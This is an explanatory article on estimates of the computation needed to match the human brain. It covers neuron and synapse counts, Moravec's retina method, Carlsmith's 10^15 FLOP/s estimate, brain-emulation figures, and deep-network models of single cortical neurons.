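# Whether human-level intelligence needs brain-scale computation: neuron counts, simulation cost and people with reduced cortex

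## From neuron counts to computing requirements: the argument and its three premises

Brain-scale computation is the amount of computing power that would let a machine match the human brain's performance. Estimates are usually near 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, give or take several powers of ten. A common method is to count the brain's neurons, or the connections between them, and multiply by the computation needed to do the work of each. People disagree sharply about whether human-level intelligence needs that much computing power.

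Forecasters care about the brain's computing power because they want to predict when machines will reach human-level intelligence, and the brain is the only working example of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the growth of computer power to estimate the year when hardware would become "equivalent" to a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, took up the same question for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive so it could guide its grants. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the brain, given the right software.

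### Neurons, brain regions and FLOP/s

A neuron is a nerve cell with a body, branches (dendrites) that take in signals, and a long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, a spike, runs down the axon. The axon ends at a synapse, the connection through which one neuron influences another. The spike can release chemicals there, which drift across a thin gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers often represent the size of that push with one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with past activity on both sides of the synapse.

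The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is about 2.6 mm thick and has an area of 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres, according to *Length of the Neurogenic Period*. Flattened, it would cover roughly three sheets of A4 paper. Language and abstract thought depend heavily on it. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is best known for coordinating movement. Brain tissue is divided into grey matter, which contains most neuron bodies and synapses, and white matter, which consists of the long fibres that connect regions. A young adult's white matter contains 150,000 to 180,000 km of insulated fibre, according to *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003).

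Computing power is measured here in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) a computer does per second. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. The unit measures only the arithmetic a computer would need to do the same job as the brain, so using it doesn't require believing that the brain itself performs FLOPs. It leaves out memory and the speed of moving data around, which Carlsmith considers just as crucial but assumes the machine has enough of.

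### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

For years textbooks gave 100 billion as the number of neurons in the human brain. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls an informal survey of senior neuroscientists in 2007, in which most believed the figure but none could cite an original source. Counting cells in thin slices and extrapolating works badly for a whole brain, because neurons are packed much more densely in some places than in others.

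Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, dealt with the unevenness by turning brain tissue into a uniform suspension of nuclei. They cut each brain into cortex, cerebellum and everything else, then ground the pieces in a detergent solution that breaks cells apart but leaves their nuclei whole. They stained the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, shook the liquid to spread them evenly, counted those in a small measured volume under a microscope, and scaled up to the full volume. To separate neurons from other cells, they added an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked what fraction of at least 500 nuclei carried it. Processing one brain took four to six weeks.

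| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 82% | 16.3 billion | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 billion | 80% |
| Everything else | 8% | 0.7 billion | under 1% |

The total was 86 billion neurons. NeuN misses a few types of neuron, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, though Azevedo and colleagues think the undercount is too small to matter.

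A bigger worry is that the average is based on four brains, all from men. The mathematician Alain Goriely worked back from the published summary statistics to individual counts of 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion neurons, and in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) he asked how precisely they determine the average for men in general. The standard 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, n the number of brains and t a multiplier that grows as samples shrink. With s = 8.1 billion, n = 4 and t = 3.18, the margin is about 13 billion, so the true average could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

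Goriely could find only one other whole-brain count, and it widens the range of estimates. Roberto Lent, a co-author of the 2009 paper, led a group that used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and found between 62 and 72 billion neurons. All five counts were below the lowest count for the men in the 2009 paper. Age is a doubtful explanation because healthy people seem to lose few cortical neurons as they get older, and Goriely knows of no evidence that neuron number differs between men and women whose brains weigh the same. The women's brains were lighter on average, which would explain much of the gap if neuron number rose in proportion to brain mass, but it did not among these five. The gap might also come from an unnoticed difference between the laboratories.

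Lent replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), defending the method and citing the difficulty of post-mortem research, but recommending caution in using the numbers. Christopher von Bartheld, who has reviewed the history of cell counting, also replied. According to the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he agreed that no one should expect every brain to contain exactly 86 billion neurons, but thought rough estimates and ranges were still worth having.

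Goriely's objection is correct but matters little for hardware estimates. The range of 61 to 99 billion neurons spans a factor of 1.6, while estimates of the computation each neuron requires differ by factors of thousands. It matters more whether one counts the whole brain or only the cortex, and cortical counts also vary widely. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, sampled slices from 94 Danish brains and found averages of 19 billion neurons in women and 23 billion in men. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion, and in each study individuals differed by 100% or more.

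### Synapses

Many estimates use synapses instead of neurons, but synapse counts are less certain. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) gives an average of 164 trillion, based on electron-microscope samples of five young men's brains. The neocortex is nearly all of the human cortex, so this works out to very roughly 10,000 synapses per cortical neuron.

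People mostly extrapolate synapse counts outside the cortex. *Scale of the Human Brain*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, starts with 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, which fills about 80% of the brain's volume but uses about 44% of its energy. If synapses are proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times the neocortical number; if they are proportional to energy use, it has about 2.3 times. This gives a range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, which is a reasonable guess. The cerebellum holds four-fifths of the brain's neurons but doesn't dominate the synapse total, because most of its neurons are tiny granule cells with only a handful of synapses each. This is one reason arguments about intelligence tend to use the cortical count of 16 billion neurons rather than the 86 billion for the whole brain.

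### The three premises

The argument itself is short. Take the number of neurons that human-level intelligence requires, multiply by the computation that each one's work would cost, and treat the product as the hardware a machine must have. "Human-level" here means as good as a capable adult across cognitive tasks generally. Carlsmith's examples include writing code for a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. Three premises hold the argument up:

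1. Human-level intelligence needs about as many neurons as a human cortex has.
2. Reproducing one neuron's contribution costs a certain amount of computation.
3. A machine must reproduce what neurons do, one for one.

Support for the premise about neuron number comes mainly from comparing species. Herculano-Houzel makes the strongest version of the claim, that cognitive ability varies with the absolute number of neurons, not brain size. A capybara's brain weighs 75 g and a capuchin monkey's 52 g, yet the monkey is far more versatile. Her explanation is that neurons become more thinly spread as rodent brains get larger, while their density stays nearly constant as primate brains get larger. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that a brain of 100 billion neurons would weigh over 45 kg if it scaled like a rodent's and 1.45 kg if it scaled like a primate's.

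Elephants show that the location of neurons matters as well as their total number. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that the African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, with 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. Its cortex has twice the volume of ours but only 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number. That fits the premise, but the long-finned pilot whale doesn't. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, found more neocortical neurons in it than in any mammal studied up to then, including humans. Crows and parrots also fit poorly, but for the opposite reason, since they solve complex problems with far fewer neurons than we have.

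The argument also has a logical gap, because a trend across species could show that more neurons usually help without showing that a given level of intelligence can't run on fewer. Brain volume is a poor proxy for neuron count even among humans. Of Lent's five brains, the lightest (1,014 g) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 g) had 63 billion. A scan of a person with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the brain, shows the tissue's volume but doesn't directly give its neuron count.

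The premise about computation per neuron has no agreed number. Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s evenly among 86 billion neurons gives each about 12,000 FLOP/s, and whether that is more or less than needed depends on what in a neuron matters. Carlsmith found that experts start from opposite defaults. Some start with simple neuron models that have had some success and ask for a reason to add detail, while others start with the full biophysics and ask for a reason to leave any of it out. Because so little is settled, their estimates depend heavily on where they start.

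The premise that is easiest to leave unstated is that a machine must copy the brain neuron for neuron. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers without imitating any of the neurons a person uses for the same calculation. If reasoning or language can also be done another way, then multiplying the number of neurons by the computation per neuron gives the computation needed to simulate a brain, which may be very different from the computation needed for intelligence. Carlsmith acknowledges that the most efficient methods "need not resemble the brain's ways". The 10^15 figure is therefore an estimate of how much computation would suffice. Treating it as the amount a machine *needs* requires the copying premise, which a good deal of loose talk about brain-equivalent hardware assumes without saying so.

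Any one of the three premises can be false while the others are true. If a quarter of the usual neurons is enough, the computing requirement falls to a quarter, even if the forecaster was right about how much computation each neuron needs. If each neuron needs a thousand times more computation than assumed, the requirement rises a thousandfold for the same number of neurons.

### Running a mind and training one

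The argument concerns the computation needed to *run* a mind, which is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. Training a system takes a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP. The two can differ enormously in size. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 FLOP to process one image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Training involves running the system many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself during training.

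A computer that could run a human-level mind might therefore be far too weak to produce one. This is a more precise version of an old objection to Moravec and Kurzweil, that hardware is useless without the right software. Both acknowledged the problem and had further arguments about it. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used brain-based estimates of the computation needed to run such systems as one input to a forecast of when people could afford to *train* them. The distinction between running and training is less clear in brains, because their synapses change while they work. For scale, 10^15 FLOP/s for thirty years (about 10^9 seconds) adds up to about 10^24 FLOP.

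### Four answers

Some people hold that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain to reach human-level intelligence. They accept all three premises, assume a moderate amount of computation per neuron, multiply it by the number of neurons, and treat the result as roughly correct.

Others expect the requirement to be far higher. They argue that a single neuron does much more than add up its inputs, so the usual estimate of computation per neuron is too low.

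People who think human-level intelligence needs far less than brain-scale computation point to clever birds and to people who live ordinary lives with much of their brain tissue missing or squeezed thin. They deny that intelligence needs as many neurons as a full human cortex has, and some also argue that good software could do the same work as neurons with less computation.

The remaining answer is that we can learn little from the comparison in either direction, because a machine built on other principles might need more computation than a brain or much less. People who hold this view reject the assumption of one-for-one copying, so for them even exact figures for the number of neurons and the computation each one requires would not answer the question.

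## Estimating the brain's computation: Moravec's retina and Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, rather than by counting neurons. The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of seeing, and he chose it because engineers could already write programs that did something similar. He worked out how much computing power it took to do the retina's job, then multiplied by how many times larger the brain is than the retina.

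### From the retina to the brain

Light falls on about 100 million light-sensitive cells in the retina. Their signals pass through two further layers of cells, and the last of these, the ganglion cells, send the result to the brain along the million or so fibres of the optic nerve. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting on one small patch of the scene, and supposed that the retina does two things with each patch: it detects edges and it detects motion. In his experience with robot vision, a program needed about 100 calculations for either. He allowed ten detections a second, roughly the rate at which people stop being able to tell separate images apart. Carlsmith sets out the sum:

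1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec assumed the retina weighs 0.02 g, which makes the brain about 75,000 times heavier. He rounded that to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. For this purpose, a calculation is roughly one FLOP.

Mass is only one way to scale up. Carlsmith tried several others, and they give quite different answers.

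| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain, calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 |

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar puts the retina's weight at 0.4 g, twenty times Moravec's figure, which is why scaling by mass gives such a wide range. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the rest of the brain have different structures, and preferred to scale by neuron count. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so they are a poor unit for measuring the rest of the brain.

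The weakest step is the assumption that the retina is typical of brain tissue. The retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain. Its cells have fewer connections than those in the cortex, and signals cross it almost entirely in one direction, while the cortex is full of loops. It also has to be transparent, because light must pass through its other layers to reach the light-sensitive cells. A gram of cortex might therefore do much more computing than a gram of retina. Moravec argued the reverse, that evolution has probably made the retina more "computationally dense" than average brain tissue because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. But nobody has measured how much computing a gram of cortex does, which is what the method is meant to estimate.

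Moravec's estimate for the retina also leaves out some of what the retina does. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash failed to appear, adjust to different light levels and suppress vision while the eye jumps between points. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict exactly when ganglion cells will fire. Carlsmith estimates that covering a whole retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s with a network trained on salamander cells and 10^14 FLOP/s with one trained on primate cells. These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's, and they imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

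Carlsmith gives these higher numbers little weight, with good reason. The salamander network uses about 20 billion FLOP/s almost regardless of how many ganglion cells it predicts. That is about 2 billion per cell for the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, but only about 10 million per cell for 2,500 cells. So the estimate for a whole retina depends on a guess about how many cells can share a network. He also points out that a program that names objects in photographs uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. That program takes larger images than the salamander network, and it must do some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, as well as much that the retina doesn't do.

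### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith considered four methods, which he calls mechanistic, functional, limit and communication. Moravec's calculation is an example of the functional method. Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which starts from the brain's cells. He reasons that processes inside a neuron can affect a task only by changing the signals it sends to other cells. A model that sends the right signals can therefore leave out most of the chemistry behind them.

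The main computation is handling spikes as they arrive at synapses. The estimate multiplies the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by the number of arithmetic operations needed to work out each spike's effect.

| Factor | Low | High | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 times |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times |
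| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| **FLOP/s for the brain** | **10^13** | **10^17** | **10,000 times** |

Counting in powers of ten, the middle of that range is 10^15.

The upper figure for synapses is probably too high. It comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by a textbook value of 10,000 synapses each, which is far too many for the cerebellum's granule cells. If the true number is at most 3.2 × 10^14, the top of AI Impacts' range, the highest total falls from 10^17 to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

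Assumptions about firing rates have caused bigger errors. Many older estimates assumed 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain it as an average. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated from the energy each spike uses that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. Even when he chose every parameter to underestimate that energy, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, but they may be biased towards busy cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted used 1 to 10 spikes per second, and a true average of 10 would raise the top of his range to 10^18 FLOP/s.

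The number of FLOP per spike matters most and has the least evidence behind it. The low estimate of one FLOP assumes that each arriving spike only adds the synaptic weight to the next neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this addition. The high estimate of 100 FLOP starts with the 40 that Sarpeshkar allows for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The rest allows for whatever this simple model leaves out.

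The estimate also assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, often a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one FLOP per update, the total is 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any allowance for complexity. Carlsmith admits that counting spikes instead of time steps is "doing a lot of work" in his estimate. He regards the computation spent on idle connections as a problem for hardware designers and thinks it tells us little about the brain.

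### Firing, learning and everything else

A model must also compute whether each neuron fires, and it may have to do this far more often than the neuron fires. Carlsmith estimates the computation required by three models of firing. The simplest resembles a unit in an artificial neural network and requires about 100 FLOP/s per neuron if it updates every 10 milliseconds. Eugene Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, requires about 13,000. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents crossing a neuron's membrane, requires about a million. For 100 billion neurons, the totals are roughly 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

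Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, and he suspects many computational neuroscientists would agree. The main evidence against his view is a deep-network model of a single cortical neuron, which would require about 10^21 FLOP/s if scaled to the whole brain.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. In some standard models, adjusting a synapse takes only 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Many of the changes involved in learning are also slow. Over two weeks, adult mice lost and regrew only 3 to 5% of the tiny spines on their dendrites where synapses form. Carlsmith therefore allows at most 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, which keeps it within the existing range. The neuroscientist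 Konrad Kording disagreed. He suggested that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, and there are far more of these than synapses.

Brains also signal in other ways. Neurons release peptides that drift through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells, but it may take about 400 spikes to release one packet. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, probably process some information, but there are only about as many glia as neurons, and by one estimate each uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith's best guess is that these mechanisms add little to the total. He bases this largely on his impression that neuroscientists treat them as secondary, though he allows that their view may partly reflect what their instruments can measure.

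The budgets for synapses and for firing decisions both run from 10^13 to 10^17, but this agreement shouldn't be reassuring, since Carlsmith says that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent". Older estimates offer little extra support because most of them multiply the same kinds of numbers, so if the basic approach is wrong, they are all wrong.

### The same sum for the cortex alone

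Using 164 trillion synapses for the neocortex and keeping the other factors unchanged gives a range of 1.6 × 10^13 to 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The top of the range drops about sixfold. The bottom rises slightly because Carlsmith's rounded low figure for the entire brain, 10^14 synapses, is smaller than the count for the neocortex alone, which shows how coarse the inputs are. Lennie calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex, and using that figure narrows the range to 2.6 × 10^13 to 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

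A fairer comparison uses AI Impacts' synapse figures for both the neocortex and the whole brain. By those figures, the neocortex has 44% to 78% of the brain's synapses, so simulating it alone takes roughly a quarter to a half less computation. The reduction is larger if firing decisions take up most of the computation, because the cortex has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. With Izhikevich's model, the estimate falls from about 10^15 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

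Carlsmith doesn't apply this discount because he wants a budget that covers every task a brain can perform, and he suspects that some, perhaps calligraphy or neurosurgery, depend heavily on the cerebellum. Someone who cares only about language and reasoning could reasonably apply the discount, but it would change the answer by less than the uncertainty in any one of the three factors.

### Function, energy and communication

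Carlsmith also applies the functional method to the visual cortex. He uses EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. It needs 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, which is about as fast as people can recognise them. In his middle case he multiplies this by 100, to 10^12 FLOP/s, because people cope better than the network with unfamiliar kinds of picture. He then assumes that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

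Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up" and compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" More data may not fix them, because the visual cortex also responds to an animal's movements and to its sense of where it is, so there may be no definite share of it that labels pictures.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with speech recognition and translation. If a speech system running at 10^9 FLOP/s does the work of at least 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain's work would take no more than 10^12 FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Drexler concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

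The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce each step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform only about 10^21 of them per second.

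Neither condition follows from the physics. In principle, a computer can perform any calculation in reversible steps that erase nothing, and a brain that worked that way would not be bound by the ceiling. Carlsmith doubts that the brain does, because neurons waste so much energy. A single spike in the cortex gives off 10^10 to 10^11 times *kT*. A nearly reversible computer would also require extraordinary precision, and the brain is warm and noisy, with large components. He therefore thinks the ceiling is probably right, but that Landauer's principle does little to establish it.

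The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, roughly estimated that neurons exchange 10^11 bytes per second with their neighbours and 10^9 across the brain. Nvidia's V100 chip moves 10 times as much over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones, so perhaps the brain also computes no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. The chip's limited memory undermines this comparison. If each synapse stores about a byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

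AI Impacts treated the brain as a network in which each spike arriving at a synapse follows one link, and compared it with eight supercomputers whose speed at following links was known. If brains have the same balance of communication and arithmetic as those supercomputers, they perform the equivalent of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate starts from the same count of spikes at synapses as the mechanistic sum, so it isn't really separate evidence.

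| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional: Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional: networks that predict retinal spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional: visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

### Enough, but perhaps not necessary

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These are personal degrees of confidence, and the two figures differ by a factor of a million. Someone could accept both judgements and still think there is a substantial chance that the true requirement is a thousand times the lower figure.

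If he is right, the computing power to run such a system was already affordable in 2020. Ten V100s, at about $10,000 each, supplied 10^15 FLOP/s for roughly $100,000. This estimate ignores memory and the difficulty of making them work together.

Coefficient Giving warns that some of Carlsmith's report may be outdated, and AI Impacts has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. The functional method is the most dated, because in 2020 it had to rely on programs that did one narrow job, such as labelling photographs or transcribing speech.

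Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why an amount of computation can be sufficient without being the minimum. If an existing bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build a bridge there. A better engineer might need far fewer, but counting the bricks in the old bridge won't show how many. The brain is like the old bridge, and evolution built it under constraints that human designers don't share. It had to grow from a limited set of genes, fit inside a skull and run on very little power, and evolution could never scrap the design and start again.

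Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and works about as efficiently as anything could. If so, no program could do those tasks with much less computation, and the budget may be closer to a minimum. Carlsmith didn't investigate the claim, and it may not matter to a forecaster concerned with tasks such as writing software or reviewing papers, unless the claim covers those tasks too.

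### Imitating the tissue and matching its performance

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave much larger estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain. They considered many levels of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants in a workshop on brain emulation thought most plausible, with the earliest year in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough computing power for each.

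| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network: which neurons fire, and when | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology: also voltages and currents within each cell | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome: also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

The earliest of those dates proved too early. At the V100's 2020 price, $1 million bought about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the spiking network needs.

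Even the lowest estimate in the table is a thousand times Carlsmith's best guess. The gap arises partly because Sandberg and Bostrom count operations for every synapse at every time step, a thousand times a second, while Carlsmith counts them only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith also calculates that their inputs give 10^19 FLOP/s (10^15 components × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second), rather than 10^18.

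The rest of the gap exists because the estimates have different aims. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to imitate brain tissue, whereas Carlsmith estimates the computation a machine needs to perform tasks as well as the brain does, whatever happens inside it. Someone who hopes to preserve a particular person's mind may want the imitation. Carlsmith explicitly does not require his machine to reproduce consciousness or personal identity.

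Simulating a computer chip's parts can take far more computation than doing the chip's work directly. A V100 has about 20 billion transistors and ticks about a billion times a second. An investigator who had no idea how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Programmers found a similar gap when they simulated every transistor in the 6502, an old microprocessor that ran at about a million ticks per second. On a computer running at about a billion ticks per second, their simulation ran at only a thousand.

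We know which level of description matters in a chip because people designed it to do arithmetic, but nobody knows which level matters in a brain. If thinking depends on the exact voltages along a neuron's branches, a model that leaves them out won't think properly, and the computation needed to match the brain's abilities rises towards the amount needed to emulate it. Most of the workshop's participants apparently expected an emulation to need at least the detail of a spiking network, but they were a self-selected group and were asked about emulation rather than about matching the brain's abilities.

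Carlsmith's mechanistic sum falls between the two aims. It leaves out nearly all the chemistry but counts every synapse and every spike, so it estimates the computation needed to run a simplified copy of the brain. Matching the brain's performance may take far less. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can often summarize the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, perhaps because neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many of them to represent one thing. A computer's components are reliable, so a program might track the ten variables and ignore the individual neurons. Carlsmith thinks that even less than 10^13 FLOP/s could then be enough, and writes that with more time he would have investigated this possibility first. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has also argued for a figure lower than 10^15.

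## How much computation one cortical neuron performs

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) found in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* that an artificial neural network had to be large to copy one cortical neuron. This is the best evidence that estimates based on simple counts of synapses and spikes underestimate the brain's computing requirement. If every cortical neuron performs as much computation as a network that size, the 10^15 FLOP/s estimate is too low by a factor of a few hundred thousand.

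### Fitting a network to a neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues copied a simulated neuron, a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory type in the cortex. The model divides the cell's dendrites into short segments and calculates the voltage in each. They gave it 1,278 synapses, half excitatory and half inhibitory, and fed them random spikes at rates that drifted over time. They recorded the voltage at the cell body and the time of each output spike to the nearest millisecond.

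They then trained artificial networks to predict that output from the same input spikes. Such a network has layers of units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The researchers first fitted a point neuron with 100 synapses, and a single hidden unit, meaning one between the input and output layers, was enough. For the layer 5 cell, which was much harder, the network that worked had seven layers of 128 units and used a stretch of recent input at every millisecond.

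They scored the network's spike predictions by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The network scored 0.991. Even 0.9 would be poor here, because milliseconds without a spike outnumber those with one by hundreds to one, so even a small rate of false alarms would produce more false alarms than real spikes. The network also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

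The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), put the required depth at five to eight layers. That range is somewhat uncertain, because *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the network's accuracy had nearly levelled off by four layers.

Most of the difficulty in predicting the neuron's spikes came from its NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated synapses, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units predicted the spikes just as well (AUC 0.991).

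### Why a branch does more than add

When a spike reaches an excitatory synapse, the synapse releases glutamate, and two kinds of receptor on the receiving neuron respond. AMPA receptors let current in at once, whatever the voltage, and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors bind glutamate, but a magnesium ion blocks their channel until the voltage around it has risen.

When one spike arrives on a quiet branch, the AMPA current raises the voltage slightly, the NMDA channels stay mostly blocked, and little reaches the cell body. If ten spikes arrive at neighbouring synapses within a few milliseconds, together they raise the local voltage enough to unblock some NMDA channels. Current through those channels raises the voltage further, which unblocks more of them. This produces an NMDA spike, a surge within the branch that is much larger than the sum of the ten spikes' separate effects.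 If the same ten spikes land on ten different branches, there may be no surge. A point neuron produces the same output in both cases because it adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive.

A neuron's response also depends on when its inputs arrive. In the simulated cell, NMDA current faded with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 for AMPA, so recent input continues to affect a branch. In a simulation from *Active dendrites enable robust spiking computations despite timing jitter*, three NMDA spikes that began 50 milliseconds apart on different parts of the dendrites still added up at the cell body and made the neuron fire. The order of inputs can matter too. When Beniaguev and colleagues fitted a network with four hidden units to a single branch with nine synapses, one of the units responded best to inputs that swept from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

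In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Bartlett Mel and a colleague had already found that a two-layer network, with one layer for the branches and one for the cell body, explained 94% of the variation in a simulated pyramidal cell's output, while a one-layer network explained 82%. But the review *Dendrites and Efficiency* points out that the earlier studies predicted a neuron's average firing rate. Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, which is a stricter test. It isn't clear that a copy of a neuron would have to pass that test to work in the brain.

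### From one cell to the cortex

Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs to run, and Beniaguev told him the estimate looked about right. Each step below is one multiplication followed by one addition, or two FLOP:

- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 units = 5.7 million steps
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million steps

Carlsmith rounded the total to 10 million steps per simulated millisecond, which comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. The 16 billion neurons of the cortex would then need 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 320,000 times the 10^15 estimate. This assumes that every cortical neuron needs as much computation as a layer 5 pyramidal cell. Carlsmith's whole-brain figure of roughly 10^21 FLOP/s extends that assumption to the granule cells in the cerebellum.

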